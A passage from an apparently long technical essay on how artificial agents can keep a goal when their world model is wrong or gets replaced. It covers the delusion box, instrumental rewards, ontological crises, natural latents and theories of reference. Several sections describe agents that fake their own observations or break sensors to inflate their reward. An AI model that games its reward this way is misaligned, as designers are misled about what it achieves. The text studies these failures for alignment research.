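Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study this weakness in variants of AIXI. Their delusion box is a filter between the agent and the rest of the world. At each step, the agent's action includes a program $d_t$, and the agent receives

$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

where $o^e_t$ is the observation that the world behind the box produced. A program that copies its input changes nothing. Any other program can replace the observation with whatever the agent prefers to see.

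Suppose the agent's observations include a reward between 0 and 1. Let $P$ be the agent's probability that the box exists, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least $P$, because the agent can program it to show a reward of 1. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

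$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If 60 percent of nights are quiet, this threshold is 71 percent. The agent will usually start sooner, because the calculation assumes that trying a box that isn't there gives no reward and that a world without a box gives the full reward.

Ring and Orseau consider three other agents. One wants its observations to show that it has reached a goal, and each step of delay halves the goal's value. If the box can show the right observations in one step and honest work would take ten, this agent uses the box once $P$ is above 1 in 512. Another wants to predict its observations, so it programs the box to show something predictable. Only the third, which wants to rule out as many hypotheses as possible, avoids constant use of the box, because it can't learn about the world from a display it programmed itself. But this agent doesn't care about quiet nights, and it would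 choose a noisy house if the noise were more informative. Ring and Orseau argue for these conclusions but don't present them as theorems.

An agent can use the box without a correct model of it. It only has to learn that some action leads to good observations, as the camera agent did with the light switch.

Hibbard responded to the delusion box by defining the goal in terms of the agent's model. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he accepts that this requires an accurate model, but argues that an agent with an inaccurate one will fail in much simpler ways anyway. It might mistake a pistol for a hair dryer and shoot itself. That mistake has visible consequences, but the camera agent's model was wrong about happiness even though it predicted its three readings perfectly.

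### Rewards that the agent doesn't perceive

In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Kosoy (2019) proposes goals about the world that depend only on differences some observation could reveal. The agent doesn't have to make that observation. For example, someone who donates to a malaria charity usually doesn't see the result, but could in principle go and check.

She starts with a partially observable environment with finitely many states, actions and observations. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the probability of moving to state $s'$ and receiving observation $o$ is $T(s', o \mid s, a)$. Each state has a reward $R(s)$ between 0 and 1, which the agent may not perceive. The agent is uncertain about both $T$ and $R$ and has a prior over the possibilities.

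Such a problem can be impossible to learn, even if the agent knows $R$ and can undo every mistake. In a haunted-house version of Kosoy's example, the ghost makes no noise. Its initial mood gives a reward of 1/2. After each evening it is either content, which gives a reward of 1, or discontented, which gives 0. Under one hypothesis, incense makes the ghost content and hymns make it discontented, and under the other, the effects are reversed. The agent observes only silence whatever it does, so it never learns which hypothesis is true.

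Replacing the unseen reward with its expected value given the agent's history hides the problem, although every policy keeps the same expected utility. With even odds, the expected reward is 1/2 after every evening, so the agent appears to do as well as possible whatever it does. If each round has 0.9 times the weight of the one before, its expected total is 5. An agent that knew which practice worked would get 9.5, and experience never narrows the gap. Kosoy traces the problem to a reward that depends on a label in the model that affects nothing observable.

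### States defined by what they lead to

She therefore replaces the model's states with instrumental states. An instrumental state specifies, for every course of action, the probability of every sequence of observations that could follow. If two states in a model give the same probabilities, they are the same instrumental state, even if they have different names in the model.

Suppose the agent in the haunted house has one evening left, on which it can burn incense or sing hymns, and the night will be quiet or noisy. The instrumental state is the pair of probabilities $(p_S, p_H)$ of a quiet night after smoke and after hymns. The possible pairs form a square. The agent that assumed the two probabilities add up to 1 considered only a diagonal of this square, which doesn't include the house with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9.

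An instrumental reward function $R$ gives a score to every instrumental state. Kosoy requires it to be continuous, which limits how much the distant future can matter, and affine. For any states $\mu$ and $\nu$ and any probability $q$, affine means that

$$R(q\mu + (1-q)\nu) = q\,R(\mu) + (1-q)\,R(\nu)$$

This is because no experiment can distinguish the mixed state on the left from a lottery between $\mu$ and $\nu$. For example, suppose an agent with one evening left scores a house by the success rate of its better practice. Houses with rates (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) both score 0.9. To the agent, a coin toss between them looks the same as a house with rates (0.5, 0.5), which scores 0.5, so Kosoy's definition rules out this goal.

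Kosoy proves that instrumental reward functions are exactly the expected scores of experiments, as functions of the state in which the experiment starts. An experiment here is a procedure that is certain to end eventually, with a bounded score for each history it might produce. For example, the agent can estimate the average of $p_S$ and $p_H$ by tossing a coin to choose between smoke and hymns and scoring 1 for a quiet night. In the house with rates of 0.6 and 0.9, its expected score is 0.75.

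An experiment may destroy what it measures. Kosoy imagines an agent that makes paperclips inside a closed box, using levers on the outside. It can look inside through a shutter, but opening it makes the machinery ruin the paperclips. The agent has to look sometimes to learn how the levers work, but it keeps the shutter closed most of the time because its reward is for the paperclips, not for seeing them.

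The camera agent could also have a goal of this kind. In a lit room, a happy person smiles with probability 0.9 and an unhappy one with probability 0.8. Suppose the experiment is to turn on the light, take one picture, and score 2 for a smile and −8 for no smile. The expected score is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 8 = 1 for a happy person and 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 8 = 0 for an unhappy one. One picture is weak evidence of whether a person is happy, but the average score over many people is close to the share who are happy.

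The designer has to know the rates of 0.9 and 0.8 to choose these scores. If the rates change, the reward is still defined but no longer measures happiness. A camera that always reports a smile gets an expected score of 2, twice the expected score for a happy person, so the agent has a reason to break the camera. An experiment with more readings could give a low score to a camera stuck on smiles, but only if the designer anticipated that fault. Instrumental rewards therefore remove the incentive to fake a result only when the experiment would detect the fake.

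### What the agent can learn

Kosoy proves a bound on regret in a simpler setting, in which the agent sees which state it is in but doesn't know what that state is worth. Her example is a robot that sorts gold and silver balls by weight. It can tell the metals apart by color, but it has to run an experiment to find out which is heavier. As the weight $\gamma$ of each round relative to the one before approaches 1, the average regret is at most about

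$$C\,\sqrt[3]{(\tau + t_{\text{est}})(D_1+1)(D_2+1)(1-\gamma)\ln\tfrac{1}{1-\gamma}}$$

Here $C$ is a constant, $t_{\text{est}}$ is the longest expected duration of the experiment, and $\tau$ limits how much the agent's position can affect its total future reward. $D_1$ and $D_2$ measure how complicated the set of possible reward functions is.

A rough calculation explains the cube root. Suppose an agent has a goal that covers $N$ rounds and spends a share $\varepsilon$ of them on experiments. It loses about $\varepsilon$ per round by experimenting and about $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon N}$ per round from errors in its estimates. The two losses are equal when $\varepsilon = N^{-1/3}$. If $N$ increases a thousandfold, per-round regret falls about tenfold. For an agent that perceives its rewards, the bound is a square root and falls about 32-fold.

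The agent also has to look for information in the right places. Many algorithms explore optimistically, treating actions whose value is uncertain as if they were good. *Beyond Optimism* points out that this can fail when some rewards are unobservable, because the agent may settle on behavior that never resolves its uncertainty.

Kosoy's bound requires a finite number of states, a limit on the expected duration of the experiment, and no traps, meaning mistakes whose harm is permanent. It also assumes realizability, because it averages regret over environments drawn from the agent's own prior. The goal has a value in every environment, but the guarantee that the agent will learn to pursue it covers only environments in its model.

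### Goals that the definition excludes

An instrumental reward can't depend on a ghost that leaves no trace. This seems acceptable, since no agent could learn to please such a ghost. But if a ghost knocks according to its mood, the agent can have a goal about the pattern of knocks. Pipes that make the same knocks as a contented ghost then count as a contented ghost.

Suppose someone wants an engraver to have put their name on the plaque of a departing spacecraft. They can keep that goal as long as some course of action would catch up with the spacecraft, because instrumental states cover every course of action, including ones the agent will never take. But Kosoy's bound applies only if the expected length of the chase is limited.

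Past events are harder to account for, because if someone suffered and no trace remains, the instrumental state is the same as if they hadn't suffered. Kosoy defines a wider class of rewards that also depend on the agent's history, so an agent that saw the suffering could still count it. But this class is so wide that, for any behavior, it contains a reward function that makes that behavior optimal. She prefers the narrower class as an account of what it means to pursue a goal in the world.

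The definition also excludes many goals about what happens after the agent's death. Kosoy's example is a robot bodyguard that can save someone only by blocking bullets with its own body. If the robot receives the same blank observation forever after its death, a world where the person lives and one where they die are the same instrumental state, so the robot can't prefer one to the other. People do make such sacrifices, so this exclusion is hard to accept.

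Kosoy considers several ways around this problem. The agent could imagine that it goes on observing the world after death without being able to act, but she calls this very fragile. It could have rewards that no observation reveals, but this would give up any guarantee about learning. Or an external adviser who already knows which sacrifices are worthwhile could guide the agent, which she thinks might allow a proof that it learns to behave well. She leaves the details to future work.

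### Finding a reward function for an old goal

A designer who already has a goal in one model still has to express it as an instrumental reward. Suppose the goal is that the ghost should like smoke. In the model with one number $t$, the ghost's taste for smoke equals both $p_S$ and $1-p_H$, so three possible reward functions agree on every hypothesis:

| Reward function | Value in the model | Value in the house with rates 0.6 and 0.9 |
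|---|---|---|
| $p_S$ | $t$ | 0.6 |
| $1 - p_H$ | $t$ | 0.1 |
| Average of the two | $t$ | 0.35 |

The original goal gives no reason to choose one extension over another. Kosoy suggests picking the one that varies least, but notes that the most natural measures of variation often don't give a unique answer. Here all three functions range from 0 to 1 over the whole square, so they tie if variation is measured by range. She also suggests preferring the extension with the shortest description, which would make the goal depend on the language used for the description.

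### Predictions in other circumstances

Steinhardt also defines a good latent variable by what could be observed. He counts a value of the variable as good if it leads to accurate predictions across many counterfactual situations, including interventions. It must therefore be right about any aspect of a person's utility function that would affect their choices in one of those situations. He acknowledges that this doesn't force the whole latent variable to match reality.

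The camera agent's idea of happiness fails the criterion because the agent's model greatly overestimates how many smiles would appear if everyone became happy and the light stayed the same. A model with both causes and the right rates would pass.

However, the agent doesn't observe most counterfactual situations. Steinhardt says it is unclear how to train a system to predict them well, and he offers the criterion as a goal for such training. One commenter doubts that counterfactuals get around misspecification at all, because they are just another thing one might want to know, and a wrong model can be wrong about them too. For example, the camera agent's predictions about what would make people happy come from the same faulty model.

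Another objection is that a prediction can hold in many circumstances without revealing a cause. In the same commenter's example, one sibling's eye color predicts the other's fairly reliably because they share parents, but changing one with contact lenses wouldn't change the other. Steinhardt's criterion can exclude this mistake if the counterfactuals include contact lenses, so someone has to decide which counterfactuals to include.

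A parameter may also have no good value, as with the slope of a straight line fitted to a parabola. That slope is meaningless by Steinhardt's criterion, but an agent whose utility depends on it still needs a value for it.

### Targets that don't need a true model

Statisticians can supply one by changing what the slope refers to. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations I*, treat it as a property of the true distribution of the data instead of a parameter of a true model. For a single input $x$, the slope of the line with the smallest average squared error is

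$$\beta(P) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_P(x, y)}{\mathrm{Var}_P(x)}$$

where $P$ is the joint distribution of $x$ and $y$. A function that assigns a number to a distribution in this way is called a functional. It has a value for any distribution in which $x$ varies and the averages are finite, whether or not the relation is a straight line.

Suppose $y = x^2$ exactly, with no noise. If the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the covariance is $1/4 - 1/2 \times 1/3 = 1/12$ and the variance is also $1/12$, so the slope is 1. Other ranges give other slopes:

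| Range of inputs | Best-fitting line | Largest error within the range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | $x - 1/6$ | 1/6 |
| 1 to 2 | $3x - 13/6$ | 1/6 |
| 0 to 2 | $2x - 2/3$ | 2/3 |

The first two lines fit their own data equally well, so neither slope is truer than the other. Buja and colleagues prove that the slope depends on the distribution of the inputs if and only if the average of $y$ is a nonlinear function of $x$. Two studies can therefore use the same model and report different slopes without either making a mistake. The fit is worse over the wider range, which illustrates their point that a false model is more likely to look correct when the inputs cover a narrow range. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) warns that ignoring how the inputs vary is dangerous when the model is wrong.

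In *Models as Approximations II*, Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016) distinguish whether a quantity has a definition from whether it is meaningful. They call a functional well-specified if its value doesn't depend on where the inputs fall. This resembles Steinhardt's criterion but applies to one quantity at a time. A slope can be well-specified even if the model is wrong about the noise, as long as the average of $y$ follows a straight line.

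The definition also leads to a test that doesn't require a better model. The analyst gives more weight to some inputs than to others and checks whether the slope changes. For $y = x^2$ on the range from 0 to 1, the lower half of the data gives a slope of 0.5 and the upper half gives 1.5. Buja and colleagues apply a version of the test to counts of homeless people in Los Angeles census tracts. The coefficient for the percentage of minority residents is negative where that percentage is low and positive where it is high. But the test can't detect slope changes outside the range of the data.

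The agent that sings one evening in ten could use the same test, because $t$ is 0.6 for its nights after smoke and 0.1 for its nights after hymns.

### Moving the inputs

A target that depends on the inputs is dangerous as a goal if the agent chooses the inputs. Suppose the agent's utility is the slope of the best-fitting line. With $y = x^2$ and inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the agent scores 1. It can raise its score to 3 by moving the inputs to between 1 and 2, or to 199 by moving them to between 99 and 100, without changing the relation between $x$ and $y$.

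This problem resembles the delusion box, except that every measurement is accurate and every slope is the correct value of the functional. The same problem arises with the ghost's taste for smoke. In the house with rates of 0.6 and 0.9, an agent that wants the ghost to like smoke can raise the fitted value from 0.1 to 0.6 by burning incense every night instead of singing, without any change in the house.

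The designer can prevent this by fixing the inputs in the definition. If the goal is the slope for inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the agent gains nothing by moving the inputs elsewhere. This goal is also an instrumental reward whenever $y$ has a limited range. The experiment draws $x$ at random from that interval, observes $y$, and scores $12(x - 1/2)\,y$, which averages to 1 for $y = x^2$. But the designer needs a reason to choose that interval over the one from 1 to 2, where the same relation would have a slope of 3. The agent can also still change the relation itself, which could be good or bad.

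### Updating on a loss

The slope minimizes squared error, and other quantities minimize other losses. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, extend Bayes' rule to any such quantity. Let $\theta$ be a candidate value and $\ell(\theta, o)$ the loss it incurs on observation $o$. The agent updates its prior $w(\theta)$ to

$$w(\theta \mid o_{1:t}) \;\propto\; w(\theta)\,\exp\Big(-\eta \sum_{i=1}^{t} \ell(\theta, o_i)\Big)$$

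where $\eta$ sets how strongly the agent reacts to the data. If the loss is minus the log-likelihood and $\eta = 1$, this is Bayes' rule. With another loss, the agent learns the value with the smallest average loss under the true distribution, and it doesn't need a hypothesis about how the data arise.

Jewson explains the formula as a compromise. It gives the distribution that minimizes the expected loss, scaled by $\eta$, plus the KL divergence from the prior. The update is also coherent, meaning that updating on one part of the data and then on the rest gives the same result as updating on everything at once. *Semi-Modular Inference* (2020) states this condition as a formula.

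In the earlier example of the glued coins, the agent can take a sure 0.3 or a bet that pays 1 if exactly one head comes up. Let $\theta$ be its estimate of how often the bet pays, and let the loss be the squared difference between $\theta$ and the actual payoff. Since the bet never pays, the loss is smallest when $\theta = 0$. The agent starts with a uniform prior between 0 and 1 and watches twenty tosses without a win. If $\eta = 1$, its average estimate falls to 0.13 and it takes the sure payment. If $\eta = 0.1$, its average estimate is still 0.36 and it bets. Both agents will eventually refuse the bet, but the theory so far doesn't determine how fast they should learn.

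A loss has no natural scale, unlike a likelihood, whose scale is fixed because probabilities add up to 1. Jewson notes that multiplying a loss by a constant leaves the target unchanged but alters the agent's certainty. Statisticians have proposed ways to choose $\eta$, mostly by matching how much estimates vary between samples. An agent that learns from a single history of its own actions may not have comparable samples.

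*When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) raises a more basic objection. With a log-likelihood loss, the update produces a belief that supports ordinary decision analysis. With other losses, it generally produces a "decision posterior", a randomized rule for choosing $\theta$, and the prior is only a baseline rule. There may be no joint probability model behind it, so the usual guarantees about beliefs and plans don't automatically hold. Bissiri and colleagues, by contrast, regard their update as a valid update of beliefs, not an approximation.

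Either way, the agent has to calculate the loss from its observations. It can learn how often the house is quiet, or which practice is followed by fewer knocks, without a true hypothesis about the cause. It can't learn the ghost's mood this way, because it never observes the mood.

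## Carrying the goal over to a better model

Suppose the agent in the haunted house gets a better model, with pipes and a boiler in it. A purely Bayesian agent can't add hypotheses to its own model, so a designer or some other process has to supply the new one. The agent still wants a content ghost, but the new model has no ghost. De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, where "ontology" means the agent's model. He imagines an agent that models the world with classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its utility function calculates the temperature from the movement of atoms, but a quantum model may contain no clearly defined atoms.

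### A map between two models

De Blanc's models have finitely many hidden states. At each step the agent takes an action $x$, the model moves to a new state, and the agent receives an observation that depends on that state. A table $T^x$ gives the probability of each next state, with one column for each starting state, and a table $A$ gives the probability of each observation in each state. The old model $O_0$ and the new model $O_1$ have the same actions and observations, but only the states of $O_0$ have utilities. The procedure for giving utilities to the states of $O_1$ has these steps:

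1. Take a candidate map $\phi$ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states.
2. Take a second map $\psi$ from old states to new ones. De Blanc writes it as $\phi^{-1}$, although it need not be a true inverse.
3. Use each model to simulate the other. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, translate the new state into old states, apply the action there, and translate the result back. The combined table $\psi T_0^x \phi$ should be close to $T_1^x$, and $A_0\phi$ should be close to $A_1$. The same should hold in the other direction.
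4. Measure each mismatch by the KL divergence $D$, summed over the columns of the table, and choose the two maps that minimize the total:

$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \psi)$$

5. Give each new state $s$ the average utility of the old states that it maps to:

$$U_1(s) = \sum_{s'} \phi(s' \mid s)\, U_0(s')$$

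A programmer could do this in advance for every model the agent might adopt, so the agent would never lack a utility function. De Blanc wants the map to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models differ only in those names, the map should match them exactly, and if they are nearly the same, the match should be nearly exact.

He tested the procedure on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. The agent can move left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five locations. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them step by step. It found several local optima, and the best map from ten runs was:

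| New location | Old location 1 | Old location 2 | Old location 3 | Old location 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column gives the new utilities, because only old location 4 had a utility of 1. The agent should therefore stand at the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. If its goal had been to stand in old location 2, new location 2 would have a utility of 1 and new location 3 would have a utility of 0.503.

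The map is less precise for locations in the middle than for those at the ends. In the new model, moving left from location 3 always leads to location 2. When this move is translated through the old model, the agent starts in old location 3 with probability 0.496 and moves to old location 2, which the second map translates into new location 2 with probability 0.715. The old model therefore gives the right result a probability of only 0.496 × 0.715, or about 35 percent.

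De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and leaves continuous models and changes of sensors to others. The method also works only if the old model gave some probability to everything the new one predicts. If the agent had believed the corridor had only two locations, it would have expected always to see one end or the other, and given no probability to seeing neither. Every map would then have an infinite divergence at the middle locations, so the criterion couldn't rank the maps.

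### A map that keeps the dynamics and loses the goal

The agent that judged happiness from a camera can end up with the wrong goal even though its new model is correct. In its old model, turning a switch on makes a person happy and turning it off makes them unhappy. A happy person still smiles 85.4 percent of the time, and an unhappy person 14.6 percent. The new model has four states, one for each combination of light (on or off) and mood (happy or unhappy), and the switch changes only the light.

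The agent's old utility function gave 1 to "happy" and 0 to "unhappy". Two maps seem natural, one that follows the light and one that follows the person's mood:

| New state | True smile rate | Utility if the map follows the light | Utility if the map follows the mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lit, happy | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Lit, unhappy | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Dark, happy | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Dark, unhappy | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
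| Total divergence | | 5.6 nats | 10.5 nats |

The totals use the best second map in each case. About 5.5 nats of each total arise because the old model has two states and can't track four, and the rest depends on the map. The old "happy" state behaved almost exactly like a lit room, since the switch produced it and smiles usually followed. The switch doesn't affect a person's mood, so the state behaved very little like a happy person. No map has a lower total than the one that follows the light.

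The agent's new model is correct and includes happiness, but the transferred goal is to keep the light on. The agent may know that the person in the lit room is miserable and still give the situation the highest score. Only the name "happy" connected the state in the old model to what the designer wanted, and the procedure does not use names.

The structure of the two models can also give no basis for choosing between maps. Suppose someone wants their name on the plaque of a departing spacecraft, and in both models nothing the agent does or sees will ever depend on whether the name is there. A map that swaps "engraved" and "not engraved" then has the same divergence as one that keeps them in place, even though the swap reverses the goal.

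The procedure also never treats a goal as referring to nothing. Each new state maps to old states with probabilities that add up to 1, so a house without a ghost is assigned the utility of whichever haunted house behaves most like it. If air in the pipes affects the knocking exactly as the ghost's bad mood was supposed to, the divergence is zero and the agent tries to keep air out of the pipes. The designer doesn't have to choose a default utility, but the procedure assumes that a quiet heating system is a good replacement for a content ghost.

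### Matching a description

A designer can make use of names and descriptions by writing the goal as a specification for the agent to match to its learned model, as Hibbard proposes. His worked example has an environment with three true-or-false variables, $s$, $r$ and $v$, which change as follows:

$$r_t = s_{t-1}, \qquad v_t = r_{t-1}, \qquad s_t = r_{t-1} \text{ xor } v_{t-1}$$

Here "xor" is true when exactly one of the two variables is true. The rule for $s$ gives the opposite result 1 percent of the time. The agent sees $s$ and $v$ and can use a delusion box. At each step it sets an action variable to true or false, and it scores 1 if this matches $r$, the environment variable it doesn't observe.

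The agent spends a training period learning a model. Its observations usually repeat every seven steps, and two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, too few for a seven-step cycle, so the model needs a third. Hibbard's program checked 1,458 simple candidates and found that only the true rules, leaving out the 1 percent of exceptions, reproduce the pattern. He argues from this that the agent will very probably learn the true model. That model has exactly one unobserved variable, so the description refers to $r$.

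Hibbard then proves that the agent with this model leaves the delusion box off. The value of $r$ always equals the previous value of $s$, so an agent that watches $s$ can match $r$ every time. If it uses the box for one step, its chance of matching $r$ at the next step drops to 99 percent, and if it leaves the box on, the chance falls towards 50 percent. He also proves that a computer can calculate the utility function in finite time if the model is of a standard finite kind and the matching algorithm always halts, even when it finds no match. This doesn't show that the algorithm finds the right match, and Hibbard leaves the algorithm to other research.

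He acknowledges that a description may match no variable or several. Moving to a better model can cause either problem. "The hidden cause of the smiles" matches one variable in the camera agent's old model but two in its new one, the light and the mood. It matched a single variable only because the old model was too simple. In the haunted house, "the spirit that lives here" matches nothing in the model with pipes, while "whatever knocks at night" matches the pipes.

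Unlike de Blanc's procedure, this approach allows for a goal that matches nothing. But if the agent keeps learning, the match can change, so its goal may move from one variable to another without anyone rewriting it. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) argued that no set of rules can adequately describe human values and that AI systems should learn them statistically.

### Latent variables that another model must contain

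In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell ask when an agent can know in advance that its latent variable can be translated into another model. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observables, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice wants a guarantee that Bob's latent variable determines hers, however his model is structured.

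Two conditions matter. A latent variable $\Lambda$ satisfies mediation if the observables are independent once its value is fixed:

$$P(x_1, x_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(x_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(x_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

It satisfies redundancy if each observable alone is enough to work out its value:

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad H(\Lambda \mid X_2) = 0$$

Here $H$ is entropy, the remaining uncertainty in bits. A variable that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas in a closed container is approximately one. You can determine the temperature from any sizeable portion of the gas, and once you know it, the detailed state of one portion gives almost no information about the state of another portion some distance away.

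The main theorem is that if Alice's variable satisfies redundancy and Bob's satisfies mediation, then Bob's variable determines Alice's. The value of Alice's variable can be computed from either $X_1$ or $X_2$, and the two results are always equal. Once Bob's variable is fixed, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so the two results are also independent. Two independent quantities that are always equal can't vary, so Alice's variable must be fixed too.

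Redundancy is also necessary for the guarantee. Bob might use $X_1$ itself as his latent variable, because $X_1$ is trivially independent of $X_2$ once $X_1$ is fixed. For the guarantee to hold in that case, Alice's variable must be a function of $X_1$. By the same argument, it must also be a function of $X_2$. So if both agents' variables satisfy mediation and their predictions agree, Alice has the guarantee if and only if her variable is a natural latent.

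Real variables rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. If mediation fails by at most $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$, measured by KL divergence, and redundancy by at most $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$, then

$$H(\Lambda_{\text{Alice}} \mid \Lambda_{\text{Bob}}) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}}$$

In their example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each. The two batches nearly always have the same majority, and knowing the second batch's majority leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first's. Given the coin's bias, the batches are independent, so knowing the bias must leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority.

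The camera example shows that it can be hard to meet all the conditions at once. The old model with one hidden cause predicts three pictures of a person perfectly, so it agrees with the true model about them. Let $X_1$ be one picture and $X_2$ the other two. The single picture leaves 0.60 bits of uncertainty about the old "happy", and the pair leaves 0.39. The bound is then 1.2 bits, but a variable with two equally likely values has only 1 bit of uncertainty to begin with, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

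If the old model were right, one could infer the old "happy" almost with certainty from either of two batches of 1,000 pictures of the same person in the same light. But that model predicts smiles in about 85 or 15 percent of the pictures, while the true shares are 90, 80, 20 and 10 percent. So the premise that the models agree on observables fails. It also fails in the haunted house, where neither of the ghost's moods gives the true rate of knocking.

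An agent normally replaces a model because it predicted badly, so the premise that the old and new models agree is most likely to fail when the agent needs a translation. But agreement about part of the world can be enough. *Natural Latents* allows the models to disagree about everything except $X_1$ and $X_2$, and suggests that scientists could use natural latents to form concepts that will carry over to later theories, insofar as the present theory correctly predicts the relevant parts of the world.

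The camera agent can find such a part by ignoring the exact shares and recording only whether most pictures in each batch show a smile. Under both models, the chance of a smiling majority is even, and the two batches agree almost every time. The theorem now applies, so the old "happy" has a translation in the correct model, but that translation is again "the light is on". Translating through a natural latent preserves whatever the old variable tracked in the data, which may not be what the designer meant by it.

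*Why Care About Natural Latents?*, an informal account by the same authors, connects the theorem to the pointers problem but calls natural latents a low-level tool. Everyday concepts such as cars and trees probably need structures made of several latent variables, which satisfy different conditions. The theory of those structures was still being developed.

### Things that nearly fit the theory

Philosophers of science have a similar problem with "phlogiston", the substance that chemists once thought burning materials gave off. *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (Lewis, 1970) treats a new theory as a description with blanks in place of its new terms, while the other words keep their existing meanings. Whatever fills the blanks and makes the description true is a realization of the theory. Lewis concludes that the new terms refer to the parts of the realization if there is exactly one, and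 to nothing if there are none or several. A stronger theory is less likely to have several realizations but more likely to have none.

By this standard, if a theory defines a "ghost" as something in the house that knocks at night, has moods and calms down after incense, the word refers to nothing, because nothing in the house does all three.

Lewis adds that a false theory may come close to having a realization. We might then want its terms to refer to whatever comes nearest, "if it comes near enough". He sets this complication aside, but suggests that the real definition might be a slightly weaker theory, which the nearest candidate satisfies exactly. In the ghost example, the pipes still don't fit the theory if we drop only the claim about incense. If we also drop the claim about the ghost's moods, only the claim that something knocks at night remains, and "ghost" refers to the pipes. Whether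 this is still a slight weakening depends on how much the moods mattered to the definition.

There may also be two imperfect candidates with little to choose between them. In that case, Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, holds that the term refers equally to both. He takes his example from Hartry Field's *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), which is about the word "mass" in Newton's physics. A Newtonian body has the same mass at every speed, and its mass is also its momentum divided by its velocity. In relativity, no single quantity has both properties. Rest mass $m$ doesn't depend on speed, while momentum divided by velocity is the relativistic mass

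$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

where $v$ is the body's speed and $c$ is the speed of light. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Field argues that Newtonians' use of "mass" partially referred to each. At the speed of the Earth in its orbit, about 30 kilometers per second, the two differ by five parts in a billion. At 60 percent of the speed of light, they differ by 25 percent.

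Not everyone accepts that there is a tie. Rivadulla Ardnés (2004), in *The Newtonian limit of relativity theory*, argues that relativity also supports the view that a body's mass doesn't depend on its motion, so the word kept its referent. Petkov, in *On Relativistic Mass*, describes a long campaign by physicists against the concept of relativistic mass, and quotes a 1948 letter in which Einstein recommended using only rest mass. This preference for rest mass may settle how physicists use the word today, but it is less clear that it settles what someone in 1700 cared about when they cared about mass.

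### How near is near enough

De Blanc's procedure uses the nearest map even if it is a bad one, so one might add a maximum divergence. This wouldn't help the camera agent, because a limit of 8 nats would accept the map that follows the light and reject the one that follows the mood. The entropy bound for natural latents has a similar weakness. It measures how well one variable determines another, which is useful only if the first variable was the right one.

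How much error a reference can tolerate also depends on how close together the candidates are. Norton (2017) argues in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces* that terms keep their referents through large changes of theory when the possible referents are few and far apart, and lose them easily when the referents are crowded together. If coins weigh about 5 grams each and a bag of them weighs 51 grams, the bag contains ten coins, because the number must be whole. But a slightly wrong description of a mathematical function describes a different function, since there are others arbitrarily close to it. The candidates are also crowded in De Blanc's maps, because the maps can use any probabilities. A slight change in either model could therefore change the 0.503 in the corridor example, which would change the goal.

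Another proposal, from *How theoretical terms effectively refer* (Rivat, 2025), is that a term in physics refers if one can specify its referent within the range of conditions where the theory is empirically accurate. Newton's theory of gravity is accurate for slow bodies near the Earth, so under those conditions "gravity" can still refer to a relation between distant masses. Rivat wants scientists to be able to judge whether a term refers before a better theory arrives, which would help an agent too. But accuracy is a weak guide when the data don't distinguish between the candidates, as with the camera agent's three pictures.

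A search for anything that fits the old theory may also succeed too easily. Hilary Putnam argued that almost any world can satisfy almost any theory if all the theory's terms can be interpreted freely. Lewis replies that some things are better candidates for what a term refers to, because their boundaries follow real differences in nature. All the silver in the world, for example, is a better candidate than a collection of some coffee, a sparrow and a shoe. In his view, the correct interpretation balances the quality of the candidates against how much of the theory comes out true. For an agent, such a rule would exclude many artificial groupings of states, but it wouldn't help decide between light and mood, because both are natural variables.

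### Who decides

If a term has several candidates, something has to determine which parts of the old theory defined it and which were ordinary beliefs that could turn out false. Nothing seems to decide this, which *Theory-Dependent Terms* (Papineau, 1996) calls the main puzzle about theoretical definitions. Scientists can often leave the matter open, because for slow bodies both kinds of mass give nearly the same predictions. An agent that maximizes utility can't rely on that agreement, because it may look for conditions in which the candidates give different predictions.

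Suppose an agent wants a 1-kilogram body to have as much mass as possible, and then learns relativity. It can leave the body at rest or accelerate it to 99 percent of the speed of light:

| What the agent counts as mass | Score at rest | Score at 99 percent of the speed of light |
|---|---|---|
| Rest mass | 1 | 1 |
| Relativistic mass | 1 | 7.1 |
| Average of the two | 1 | 4.0 |
| The smaller of the two | 1 | 1 |

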